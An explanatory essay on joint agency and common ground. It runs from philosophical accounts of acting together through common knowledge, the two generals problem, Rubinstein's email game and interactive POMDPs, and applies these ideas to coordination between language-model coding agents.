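# Common ground between AI systems: mutual modelling and shared representation as the basis of joint agency

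## Acting together and acting side by side

Several agents exercise joint agency when they act together towards one outcome while each remains an agent of its own. People do this when they together cook a meal or carry a table through a doorway. Philosophers have debated what joint agency requires for about four decades, and psychologists joined the debate in the early 2000s with work on how the ability evolved and how it develops in children. AI systems now work in groups, so the question has come up for them too.

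*Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill, 2016) introduces the problem with two pairs of bridge painters. In the first case, two friends decide to paint a bridge red together, and do so in the way friends usually do things. In the second, two strangers each decide independently to paint a large bridge red, and they work towards the middle from opposite ends. The bridge is so large that neither knows about the other until they meet. Both pairs end up with a red bridge, but only the friends acted together.

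The difference between acting together and acting side by side can't lie in the outcome, which is the same in both cases. It also isn't enough that the painters produced the result between them. Butterfill imagines commuters who pile into a lift and break it with their combined weight. They break it together, in a sense, but each may be trying to keep the others out. Sharing an aim isn't enough either, because both strangers aim at a red bridge.

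Outward movement also doesn't show whether people are acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells a case from the philosopher John Searle, in which people scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing a piece in the park could make the same movements, but only the dancers would be acting together. Searle concluded that the difference must be internal: each dancer has an intention of the form "we are doing this", while each person escaping the rain has only the intention "I am running to the shelter".

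That seems close, but a "we" in the intention doesn't quite do it. Butterfill, adapting an older example, has two gangsters pull guns on each other at the same moment, each saying "Let's walk!" Each sincerely intends that the two of them walk together, and they do. Whatever this is, it is some distance from two friends out for a stroll. (Butterfill allows that it might be a lesser degree of collective agency, or a different kind, rather than none at all.)

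### The account in two claims

One influential line of thought fills the gap with two claims about how the participants stand to each other.

The mutual-modelling claim is that participants represent each other as representing them. Each friend on the bridge knows that the other is painting it with her, and knows that the other knows the same about her. The strangers don't think about each other at all.

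The common-ground claim is that when participants act jointly, the common ground they have built together constrains how they act. Common ground is what they accept for the purposes of the activity and take each other to accept. Two friends painting together might accept that the colour is red and that one of them does the railings. Neither can then switch to blue without telling the other, whereas a stranger painting beside them can switch whenever she likes.

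According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on shared intentionality, to form a joint agency, each participant must have the goal of acting together, and they must know in common ground that they share it. Each also has a role that must fit with the other's. An exchange as brief as "Want to?" and "Sure" can commit them both, and each is then entitled to rebuke the other for slacking.

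The claims are often made together, but they are separable. Two rivals at an auction may each be guessing what the other expects them to bid, which is fairly advanced mutual modelling, but they are not acting jointly. Two friends who agreed on the colour and the division of labour on Monday might paint all Tuesday without considering what the other is thinking. A defender of the mutual-modelling claim can reply that the friends had to model each other to reach Monday's agreement. Perhaps they did, but that is a weaker claim than saying they must do so to paint together.

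Each claim has critics. Most accounts that build joint action out of individual intentions require participants to have common knowledge of those intentions. *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency* (2016) argues that philosophers have mostly taken this condition for granted. It argues that people can be jointly responsible for what they do, and can treat each other as partners rather than tools, without common knowledge. This objection is most serious for the most demanding version of the mutual-modelling claim; a version that requires one or two layers of mutual awareness could survive it. The psychologist Michael Tomasello uses early joint action, before language, to help explain how higher thinking develops, but the review *Joint Intentionality* objects that his account of joint action already requires a good deal of higher thinking.

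In Butterfill's alternative, two people can coordinate without thinking about each other's plans if their own plans match, and match for good reason. For example, two people moving a table might each ask "how should we move this?" and arrive at the same plan for what both of them will do.

*Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that two people can both have a piece of information without it being common ground between them, so an experiment that doesn't separate the two cases may show only the effect of both having it. A proper test holds the information fixed and varies only whether it is common ground.

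Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, go further and try to characterise acting jointly without mentioning mental states. Their central notion is a collective goal, an outcome towards which several actions, taken together, are directed. One person's actions can have a collective goal, as when someone blocks a drain by dropping in one cigarette butt a day, and so can the actions of several agents. Intentions may direct the actions to the goal, but habit or biological function could too. This kind of account is appealing for AI systems because nobody is sure which mental states they have.

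Joint agency also does not require a group agent, which is a group that itself has something like beliefs and goals and acts on them. We can say that two friends painting a bridge together have joint agency without supposing that the pair has a mind of its own.

### What a language-model agent is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its abilities come from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good enough. The weights ordinarily stay fixed when the model is in use. An operator can run many copies of the model at once from the same set of weights.

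Running copies of the same model differ mainly in their context, which is the text each copy can currently read, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* compares context to limited human working memory. The space is finite, and a model's recall of what is in it gets worse as it fills up. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that AI agents start with extensive knowledge from training, including expectations about social behaviour, and then adapt to whatever appears in their context.

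A language-model agent is a running copy of the model that pursues a task by using tools in a loop. The model reads its context and writes a request, such as to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the updated context, and the loop can continue for hours.

Two copies of one model therefore have the same general knowledge, but neither can see what the other read a minute ago. To share that, they need a message channel, a way for text from one agent to enter the other's context. Anthropic's *Agent teams*, the documentation for a feature of its coding tool Claude Code, describes a simple one. Each agent on a team has its own context and a mailbox, which is a file, and agents can also share a task list. A new teammate gets the project's standing instructions and a starting prompt from the lead agent, but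 not the lead's conversation history. Without a channel, or some trace of each other's work in the files, two such agents are like the strangers on the bridge.

Groups of these agents are common in 2026, partly because each agent's context can hold only a limited amount of text. A lead agent can give a piece of research to a helper with an empty context and get back a summary of one or two thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one) instead of everything the helper read. Companies also give agents ongoing jobs. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes Claude agents that share the daily maintenance of a codebase, each with its own task and schedule, while people set the goals and review the output.

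Some groups form without anyone planning them. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, point out that in a large software project many developers, each with their own request, may send agents into the same code at once. No central planner sees all the requests, and gathering thousands in one place would create a bottleneck. The agents may not know of each other. Two can pick the same task, or one can repeat a fix another already made, as *Before the Pull Request* (2026) notes.

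### Two coding agents

Two coding agents, A and B, are working on separate copies of one codebase. A changes the format in which the program stores its data, and B changes the code that reads the data to expect the new format. Each can then merge its work, or add it to the shared version. If only one agent merges, the program will store data in one format and try to read it in another.

Similar cases appear in benchmarks. Mediratta and colleagues give the example of a lookup function that returns a list while the code calling it expects a dictionary. The two edits merge without a textual conflict, but the combined code doesn't work. On tasks where two pieces of work must agree on a shared interface, a single agent with both requests (Claude Opus 4.8) succeeded 86% of the time, and two agents unaware of each other succeeded 57% of the time. On tasks where the requests call for conflicting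 changes to the same code, the figures were 62% and 16%. Telling an agent that it had a peer made no significant difference. Earlier models showed a similar gap in *CooperBench* (2026), where pairs of agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both jobs.

A good description of the other agent's work does help. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) used a scripted change to alter a function that an agent's code relied on, using 12 real functions from the web framework Django. When the agent wasn't told about the change, its code failed after merging in 105 of 108 runs. When it received a short message describing the finished change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. But Xia and colleagues designed these tasks to cause such failures. In 834 runs on pairs of changes from Django's history, they found only one, probably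 because human review had already made those changes compatible. So nobody knows how often this happens in everyday work. The experiment also ensured that the message was complete and accurate. When the agents in Mediratta and colleagues' tests wrote their own messages, they usually raised the right topics, but they often read the replies too late or agreed on a design and didn't follow it, and communication recovered only a small part of the loss.

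In those tests the code gets combined whatever happens. Suppose instead that A and B each choose whether to merge, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B merges | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A merges | 10, 10 | −20, 0 |
| A holds back | 0, −20 | 0, 0 |

Let p be the probability, by A's estimate, that B merges. Holding back gives A 0 for certain. Merging gives A an expected

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20,

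which is above 0 only if p is greater than 2/3. The case is symmetrical, so B needs the same confidence in A. If each puts the other's merging at even odds, merging has an expected value of −5, both hold back, and each misses out on a gain of 10 that was there for the taking. Merely knowing that a peer exists wouldn't change this, since it does nothing to push p past the threshold.

If A and B both merge, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent would do better by changing course alone. The same is true if both hold back. Bratman (2008) considers, as one starting point for a theory of small-scale joint action, that acting together might be no more than an equilibrium in which each agent pursues what he values in light of what the other is doing, and all of this is common knowledge. This idea is simple, but it seems too broad. Two people heading for the same metro station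 in a crowd may adjust their pace to avoid colliding, each in full view of the other, without walking there together. Similarly, the fact that A and B both merge doesn't show on its own that they acted jointly.

Describing A and B further requires some terms from the study of minds, which apply to software only in a thin sense. A belief, in that sense, is a state that represents things as being a certain way and guides action accordingly. An intention settles what to do and then organises the steps towards doing it, so an agent that intends to merge will run the tests first. Beliefs have different orders, depending on how deeply they are nested. "A believes the new format works" is first order, and so is "A believes B will merge", because it concerns B's action. "A believes B believes the new format works" is second order, and "A believes B believes A believes it works" is third order.

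Higher-order beliefs matter to A because B will merge only if B is more than two-thirds confident that A will. To predict B's choice, A therefore has to estimate what B expects A to do. Say A sends B a message announcing the new format and proposing that both merge, and A thinks there is an 80% chance that B has read it. If B is certain to merge after reading it and certain to hold back otherwise, A's expected payoff from merging is 4, so A should merge. But even after reading the message, B can't be sure that A is confident it arrived. If B thinks A may still be waiting for a reply, B has a reason to hold back, and A can no longer assume that B will merge after reading the message.

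## Beliefs about beliefs and the regress they start

The beliefs that coding agents A and B need about each other soon become hard to follow in ordinary sentences. Logicians have a compact notation for them.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, set out the standard definitions. An agent believes a statement p if p is true in every situation the agent considers possible. So if A thinks its message may have gone astray, A doesn't believe that B has read it. For a group G, everything else follows from that one notion:

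| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| Bel(i, p) | agent i believes p |
| E(p): Bel(i, p) for every i in G | everyone in G believes p |
| E²(p) = E(E(p)) | everyone in G believes that everyone in G believes p |
| Eᵏ⁺¹(p) = E(Eᵏ(p)) | the same again, with one more "everyone believes that" in front |
| C(p): E(p), E²(p), E³(p) and so on without end | p is common belief in G |

For two agents A and B, E(p) consists of two beliefs, because each agent believes p. E²(p) consists of four, because each agent believes that A believes p and that B believes p. If any level of the series is false, however high, p is not common belief.

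The same table defines common knowledge if "believes" is replaced with "knows". Unlike belief, knowledge has to be true. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the term "common knowledge" in 1969. Stephen Schiffer arrived at much the same idea in 1972 and called it "mutual knowledge", and in 1976 Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical form that economists adopted.

Beliefs about other people's beliefs can change what it makes sense to do. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, discusses a game from the philosopher Daniel Greco in which each student in a class writes down the name of a US state. If they all write the same one, and it isn't the state they are in, each wins $10. Suppose the professor tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine. "Maine" is then the obvious answer. If she instead whispers this to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else, every student still knows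 where she grew up, but none has much reason to expect the others to write "Maine".

### The two generals

The computer scientist Jim Gray formalised the best-known example in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals, North and South, can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

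North sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the messenger gets through. South now knows the plan, but North doesn't know that South knows it. South sends back an acknowledgement, which also gets through. North now knows that South knows, but South can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, so South doesn't know that North knows that South knows. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge about what the other knows, but the sender of the latest message never knows whether it arrived.

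*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no number of messages is enough to coordinate the generals' attack. Suppose some plan has them attack together after a certain number of deliveries. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same argument removes each earlier message in turn, until the generals attack together without any. This is a contradiction, because without messages neither of them has a plan to attack.

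Halpern and Moses then prove, more generally, that if any message might fail to arrive, communication can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without it. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, so the only plan that never leaves a general fighting alone is one under which nobody ever fights. They add that real generals would probably accept a high probability of attacking together, which is easy to plan for if messengers are reasonably reliable.

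### The email game

The coding agents need to be only two-thirds confident in each other, but agents who weigh probabilities can also fail to coordinate. Rubinstein (1989) constructed such a case in *The Electronic Mail Game*.

In the version adapted to A and B, A's format is ready with probability 0.4, and only A can see whether it is. If it is ready, the payoffs are as before (10 each if both merge, −20 for merging alone, 0 for holding back). If it isn't, an agent that merges loses 20 whatever the other does. When the format is ready, A's mail program automatically sends B a message, and each program then automatically answers every message it receives. Each message has a 0.01 chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each agent then sees how many messages its own program sent and chooses whether to merge.

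Once the format is ready, the programs send 100 messages on average before one goes missing. Typically, then, both agents know that the format is ready, both know that both know, and so on for dozens of levels. Even so, neither merges:

1. If A has sent nothing, the format isn't ready, so A holds back.
2. If B has sent nothing, either the format isn't ready (probability 0.6) or A's first message got lost (0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004). B should be over 99% confident that the format isn't ready, so B holds back.
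3. If A has sent one message and had no reply, either that message got lost (0.01) or it arrived and B's reply got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). A should put 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0099) = 1/(2 − 0.01), or about 0.503, on its own message having got lost. In that case B has sent nothing and, by step 2, holds back. So the chance that B merges is at most 0.497. A needs more than 2/3, so A holds back.
4. If B has sent one message and had no further reply, the arithmetic is the same. B should put 0.503 on its own message having got lost, and then A is in the position of step 3 and holds back. So B holds back too.

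The same reasoning applies to two messages each, three, and every higher number. A more reliable channel wouldn't help. A sender that gets no reply must always think it slightly more likely than not that its own message was lost, because the reply could be lost only if that message had arrived first. Even with a loss rate of one in a million, the probability is just over one half.

The result seems to hold beyond the original game. *Faulty Communication*, which studies variations on the game, finds that it also holds when messages are timed more realistically, and in groups of more than two who meet publicly but never all at once.

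Many people find the conclusion hard to accept. Some philosophers take it to show how much coordination depends on common knowledge. Lederman points out that it could equally count against the proof's assumptions, including common certainty that both players are perfectly rational. This point has some merit, since an engineer who watched two agents exchange fifty confirmations and then refuse to merge would probably blame the agents rather than the messaging system.

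### Public events

Messages add levels one at a time, but a public event seems to deliver them all at once. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father repeatedly asks them whether they can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and they answer simultaneously. If he says nothing else, both always say "no". If he first announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, they both say "no" the first time and "yes" the second. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said "yes" at once. Telling each child privately, without the other noticing, wouldn't have helped.

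Lewis explained common knowledge through events of this kind, and the psycholinguists Clark and Marshall (1981) pointed to copresence, in which people are present at something together and can see that they are. In the general pattern Lederman gives, some situation makes p true and also ensures that everyone knows they are in that situation. Everyone can then work out p, everyone can work out that everyone can work out p, and so on without limit.

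The fixed-point definition of common belief captures this pattern in one line:

C(p) = E(p and C(p)).

A proposition p is common belief when everyone believes both p and that p is common belief. This definition works as an equation, even though it refers to itself. Several conditions satisfy the equation, and common belief is the weakest of them, the one that all the others imply.

The fixed-point definition helps answer an old objection from the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, who held that common belief can't describe real people because it would need "an infinitely large mental capacity". Under this definition, people enter one state from which all the levels follow, so they don't have to acquire infinitely many beliefs separately. Lederman adds that people can easily hold infinitely many beliefs anyway. For example, anyone who thinks nobody has ever seen Santa Claus also thinks that nobody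 has seen him exactly n times, for every n above zero.

The impossibility proof for unreliable channels still applies to the fixed-point version. Common knowledge of p also requires everyone to come to know it at the same instant. Halpern and Moses imagine a message that is certain to arrive, either immediately or after exactly one second, and that doesn't say when it was sent. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver may have got it immediately, so has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the sender is sure, and the sender can't tell when that second began. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second, so the infinite series is never completed. A timestamp would solve this if the sender and receiver had perfectly synchronised clocks, but no real system does. Strictly speaking, then, even people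 listening to the same announcement never gain common knowledge of it.

*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) attributes the problem to the definition of common knowledge. It replaces the single instant in that definition with a separate event for each participant. The sender knows when sending that the receiver will know on receiving that the sender knew when sending, and so on. A note sent by carrier pigeon then becomes common knowledge even if the flight can take anywhere from seven to eight hours, provided the pigeon always arrives. Action-stamped common belief relaxes the timing in a similar way. The new definition deals convincingly with delays, but not with lost messages. Gonczarowski and Moses treat the email game as a different kind of failure, in which common knowledge is missing in practice as well as by the formal definition.

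### Lederman's sailboat

Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that even a perfectly public event doesn't produce common knowledge. In his example, two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show in full view of each other. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall and then replace it with another boat. If the new mast is taller and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the mast isn't taller, pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, and the fact that it is taller than the first is as public as any fact can be between two people.

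Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. People vary slightly in how tall things look to them, and Lederman uses a figure of 3%, roughly in line with experiments. So for all Roman knows, the mast looks 3% shorter to Columba, or 291 cm. But if it looks 291 cm to her, for all she knows it looks 3% shorter again to Roman, or about 282 cm. So for all Roman knows, for all Columba knows, it looks 282 cm to Roman. After 37 steps the height is 300 × 0.97³⁷, or about 97 cm, which is shorter than the first mast. One more step takes the argument from how tall the mast looks to how tall it is. So Roman and Columba lack the 38th level of "everyone knows that everyone knows" that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

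Neither contestant doubts that the mast is taller, and each may know their own mind perfectly. They are unsure only about how things look to the other person, and this uncertainty grows with each level. The figure needn't be 3%, since a smaller constant would just take more steps. Lederman says that slight variants of the argument work against common belief, and that another version suggests people can't have common knowledge of anything.

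One reply is to reject the step about perception. Perhaps Roman can sometimes know that the mast does not look slightly shorter to Columba. If such cases are frequent, the chain breaks before it reaches 97 cm. The sailboat version also applies less well to things that don't vary by degrees, such as whether a message contains the word "ready". But *Common knowledge and its limits* (Nagel, 2024) explains that Lederman's more general argument needs no measurements. According to that argument, at very high levels people no longer grasp even that they are dealing with someone capable of knowing things.

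Nagel also reports Greco's complaint that, if related arguments are sound, we have to give up explanations in economics and linguistics that appeal to common knowledge. That would be a real loss, but the complaint doesn't identify an error in the arguments, and some of those explanations might work with a weaker assumption.

Nagel keeps common knowledge but gives up the infinite series. On her account, two people have common knowledge when they are united in a single state of knowing, which they reach through signals such as eye contact. In conversation, the speaker puts something forward, and the listener's responses settle whether the pair accepts it. This fits how easy conversation feels, which would be odd if it required tracking deeply nested beliefs. Lederman doubts that there is a single state to explain, since watching a street scene together and following a conversation may have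 little in common psychologically. Either way, Roman and Columba should surely press their buttons. If Lederman's argument works, something other than common knowledge in the strict sense makes that sensible.

### Common p-belief

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) proposed common p-belief, which requires only high probability. Here p stands for a probability rather than a statement. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, every agent gives it a probability of at least p. A statement is common p-belief if a p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, every agent gives the statement a probability of at least p. Lederman notes that this definition follows the pattern of a public event rather than the infinite series. The two patterns agree when p is 1 but differ when p is lower.

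This explains why the email game goes wrong. The arrival of A's first message is the obvious candidate for a public event. But when the message arrives and B's reply gets lost, A assigns a probability of only 0.497 to the message having arrived, so the event isn't 2/3-evident, as merging requires. Choosing a later message as the event leads to the same problem.

If the automatic replies are switched off, A sends one message and B sends none. When the format is ready, A gives the message a 0.99 chance of arriving, and if it arrives B is certain that it did. Its arrival is therefore 0.99-evident. It is then an equilibrium for A to merge whenever the format is ready and for B to merge whenever the message arrives. When the format is ready, A's expected payoff is 30 × 0.99 − 20 = 9.7, which includes a one in a hundred chance that A merges alone and loses 20. The automatic replies had prevented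 this coordination. Rubinstein had already noticed that the players can coordinate if communication must stop after a fixed number of messages, as it always does in everyday life.

A smaller penalty for merging alone also helps. If it were 5 instead of 20, each agent would need a confidence of only 1/3. Then 0.497 would be enough even with the automatic replies on, and both agents could merge as soon as A's first message got through.

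Lederman thinks that retreating to common p-belief concedes too much. The arguments for it assume that the agents are commonly certain of something, and a version of the sailboat argument counts against that assumption. For instance, A and B must both treat it as certain that the loss rate is 0.01 and that the mail works as described. The objection is fair against common p-belief as a complete account of what people share, but it matters less if the question is only how reliable a channel has to be.

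### Reasoning to a limited depth

The agents could also stop reasoning early, as people seem to. Lederman cites studies in which people were more or less guessing when they had to remember reports with six nested attitudes.

In the game with automatic replies and the original payoffs, suppose B doesn't reason about A and merges as soon as it receives a message that the format is ready. A reasons one level deep, so it models B as exactly this kind of agent. If A has sent one message and received no reply, it assigns a probability of only 0.497 to B having received the message, and doesn't merge. If A gets a reply, it knows that B received the message, and merges. When the format is ready, both merge about 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99).

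If B reasons about this kind of A, it will wait for one more delivery, and if A reasons about that kind of B, it will wait for another. Each extra level of reasoning therefore requires one more delivered message. A typical exchange has about a hundred messages, so agents that reason three or four levels deep would nearly always merge, and only agents that reason without limit would wait forever.

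Stopping early is risky. If B never receives A's reply to its first message, the simple B merges anyway, at a risk that a careful agent would not accept. An agent can also misjudge how deeply the other reasons. If A expects a simple B but B is waiting for several more confirmations, A may merge alone.

### How a machine can model another agent

A program can carry out mutual modelling to a limited depth. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) describes a general method, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (interactive POMDP). An ordinary POMDP models one agent acting in a world it can't fully see. The agent gives each possible state of the world a probability, updates those probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses actions by their expected payoff. Other agents appear only as noise that sometimes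 changes the state of the world.

In an interactive POMDP, a state also includes a model of the other agent: what it believes, what it can do and see, and what it wants. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about the world and level-1 models, and so on up to a fixed depth. The recursion always ends at level 0 or at a simple rule of behaviour, like the B that merges whenever it hears. Agents can't directly observe or change each other's models, so each has to infer what the other believes from what happens in the world.

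Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi demonstrate the method with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The payoff is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening for a growl, which correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. Two agents, i and j, play side by side. If either opens a door, the tiger's position resets at random. Each can also hear, with 90% accuracy, whether the other has opened a door.

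Agent i starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, and knows that j starts at 0.5 too. Agent i listens and hears a growl from the left and no creaking door. It updates its beliefs in two steps.

Agent i first predicts what j did by solving j's decision problem from j's point of view. With j's probability for "left" at 0.5, opening a door is far too risky, so j must have listened. Agent i doesn't know what j heard, so it considers both possibilities. A growl from the left would move j's probability for "left" to 0.85, and one from the right would move it to 0.15. If the tiger is on the left, j hears it there 85% of the time, so the combination "tiger on the left, j at 0.85" has probability 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. Agent i calculates the other three combinations the same way.

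Then it corrects, using what it heard itself. Agent i multiplies the combinations with the tiger on the left by 0.85 and those with the tiger on the right by 0.15, then rescales them all to add up to 1. (The silence fits every combination equally well, since j listened in all of them.)

| Tiger's position | j's probability for "left" | After prediction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
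| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Agent i is now 85% confident that the tiger is on the left. The first and third rows add up to 74.5%, which is i's confidence that j also thinks the left is more likely. The same calculation updated i's first-order belief about the tiger and its second-order belief about what j believes.

The second-order belief helps i to predict j. When j has one move left, opening a door is worth the risk only above 90% confidence, so if j were 85% confident, it would listen again. An agent that treated j as noise would keep assigning fixed chances to j opening a door, however much evidence it had. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the two approaches and find that modelling j makes no difference to i's expected payoff when i has only one move to plan. With two moves, modelling j gives i an advantage because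 i can take account of how many moves j has left. With three, the advantage grows because i can also track how j's beliefs change.

The computation an agent needs grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. If it considers up to M models of the other agent at each level, solving its problem at level l means solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, which are already hard to solve. With ten models, that is about 10 at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) reports that the memory needed also grows exponentially with the number of agents, and that an earlier method found good solutions for groups of five when the problem had no special structure to exploit.

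A faster computer would allow more levels, but the agent would still have to stop somewhere. An agent at any fixed level can fail to predict one that reasons more deeply. To rule out such failures against every opponent, it would have to fully represent the other agent's model of it, which includes its own model of the other agent, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of doing this to the halting problem, in which no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

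## How much mutual modelling joint action needs

No agent can fully represent its partner's model of it, so joint action is possible only if it doesn't require that. Friedenberg and Halpern argue that it doesn't require common belief in the usual sense either, although researchers on teamwork had assumed for over 25 years that it did. Those researchers reasoned that each member of a team does her part only if she believes the others will do theirs, so everyone must believe that all will do their parts, believe that everyone believes this, and so on. The gap in this reasoning is that team members don't all have to act at the same time, and their beliefs matter only when they act.

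### Generals who act a day apart

Friedenberg and Halpern give an example with two generals who, unlike those in the coordinated attack problem, never need to act at the same time. General Y is on a hill above an enemy that her forces are too weak to defeat. She must move on before noon the next day, when General Z will reach the same hill. Z does not know the enemy is there. The army trains its generals for this situation. Y sets traps to delay the enemy's retreat and leaves one soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, she receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z and concludes that the plan has failed. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps and attacks. The enemy retreats into the traps and loses.

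Y and Z surely defeated the enemy together. Yet they never had a common belief about what they were doing. Until noon, Z didn't know there was an enemy, and from 11:30 on, Y thought Z would never come.

Time-stamped common belief gives each agent its own moment. For Y it is when she sets the traps, and for Z it is when he arrives. "Everyone believes p" then becomes

Eᵗ(p): each agent i believes p at its own time t(i),

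and the series continues as before, with Eᵗ(Eᵗ(p)) and so on without end. When Y sets the traps, she believes that Z will know about them at noon. When Z arrives, he believes that Y set them and that she expected him to hear of them. The higher levels follow if both generals take it for granted that generals follow their training. What Y thinks at 11:30 makes no difference, because she has already done her part.

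In a second version of the story, Y sets traps to the south of a town and later sets more to the west, so no single moment is hers. Action-stamped common belief covers this case too:

Eᵃ(p): whenever an agent acts towards the group's plan, it believes p at that moment.

A statement p is action-stamped common belief if Eᵃ(p), Eᵃ(Eᵃ(p)) and every further level are true. If the plan requires everyone to act at the same instant, they still need ordinary common belief, so the new definition doesn't solve the coordinated attack problem.

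The difference could matter in practice. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine rescuers who enter a collapsed building and prop up its roof. The way they prop it up makes leaving more dangerous until a robot has removed the roof piece by piece. They expect the robot in two to three hours, but it takes nearly eight to arrive, and by then it can't tell whether they have given up on it. A robot that required common belief would not start, and everyone inside would wait a week for heavier machinery. A robot that required only action-stamped common belief could begin at once, because the rescuers expected it when they propped up the roof.

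### Why the whole series follows

Two crooks, Jasper and Horace, independently decide to rob the same bank on the same day. Each knows about only half of the bank's security systems and disables that half. By luck, they disable all of the systems between them, and both escape with a small fortune, neither aware of the other. Friedenberg and Halpern deny that this is joint behaviour, because neither crook acted believing that the other would do his part.

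They turn this into a condition. Let D be the statement that every member of the group does its part whenever the plan requires it. The condition is that any agent acting towards the group's plan believes D at that moment. Their theorem is that this condition holds throughout a model exactly when D is action-stamped common belief throughout it. The proof is short:

1. D is action-stamped common belief if D is true at the end of every chain of a certain kind. Each link in the chain starts from a moment when some member is acting, and leads to a situation that this member then considers possible.
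2. Take the situation at the end of any such chain. The last link started from a moment when some member was acting, so by the condition that member believed D.
3. The situation at the end of the chain is one that this member considered possible so, by the definition of belief, D is true there.
4. The same goes for every chain, so every level of the series is true.

In the other direction, the first level of the series just is the condition that agents believe D when they act.

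The proof doesn't depend on the content of D, so the result holds for any statement that agents always believe when they act. The proof relies mainly on the assumption that the condition holds throughout the model, including in situations that agents merely consider possible. Suppose Z can't rule out that Y sets traps out of habit, whether or not she expects anyone to follow. Then the series fails at the second level, even if Y did expect Z to follow. Belief is also all-or-nothing here, so an agent that is 99% sure of D doesn't count as believing it. Friedenberg and Halpern say that action-stamped common belief is necessary and sufficient only "in a sense", since people may disagree about whether the condition captures joint behaviour.

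A group's membership can change while it acts. The first firefighters at a burning building start work without waiting to learn who else is coming. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore define the group as whoever fits a description at a given moment, such as "the firefighters at the scene". A firefighter's beliefs count only when she is in the group and acting for it.

### Agents that never run at the same time

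Many software agents are in the generals' position. Suppose coding agent A changes the storage format, merges its work, leaves a note asking the next agent to update the code that reads the data, and stops running. Hours later an operator starts agent B, which reads the note and updates the code. The two agents never hold beliefs about the task at the same time.

They can still have action-stamped common belief. When A merged, it believed that its successor would read the note and finish the job. When B acts, it believes that A relied on its successor to do so. A standing instruction to read the handover file before starting work would serve the same purpose as the generals' training, though Friedenberg and Halpern point out that agents don't need a prior arrangement if messages arrive reliably.

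The order of events also simplifies A's decision. B can now see that A has merged, so with the earlier payoffs B gains 10 by merging too. A should therefore merge if it is more than two-thirds confident that B will read the note. A doesn't have to wonder whether B doubts that A will merge, because B can see that it has. But if A is 80% confident, it should merge even though it isn't certain that B will do its part, so the pair fails Friedenberg and Halpern's condition. A version of the condition with a probability threshold, like the one in common p-belief, would suit such agents better.

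If A had merged without considering any successor, and B had just repaired what it found, the final code might be identical. But A and B would have acted separately, like the strangers on the bridge.

### Partners who misjudge or doubt each other

In *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, Olle Blomberg uses a counterexample to argue that joint action doesn't require common knowledge of intentions. As Friedenberg and Halpern summarise it, an agent may wrongly think that the others don't share his intention, as long as what he thinks they intend would still lead them to do what he needs. Suppose two neighbours clear a blocked path. Each intends that they clear it together, but thinks the other has come only for the exercise. They divide the work, lift the heavy branches together and clear the path. They still seem to have acted together, even though each was wrong about what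 the other intended.

In *An Account of Boeschian Cooperative Behaviour*, Blomberg argues that philosophers who analyse joint action using only the concepts needed for individual action either don't need the common-knowledge condition or have an analysis that fails to capture intentional joint action.

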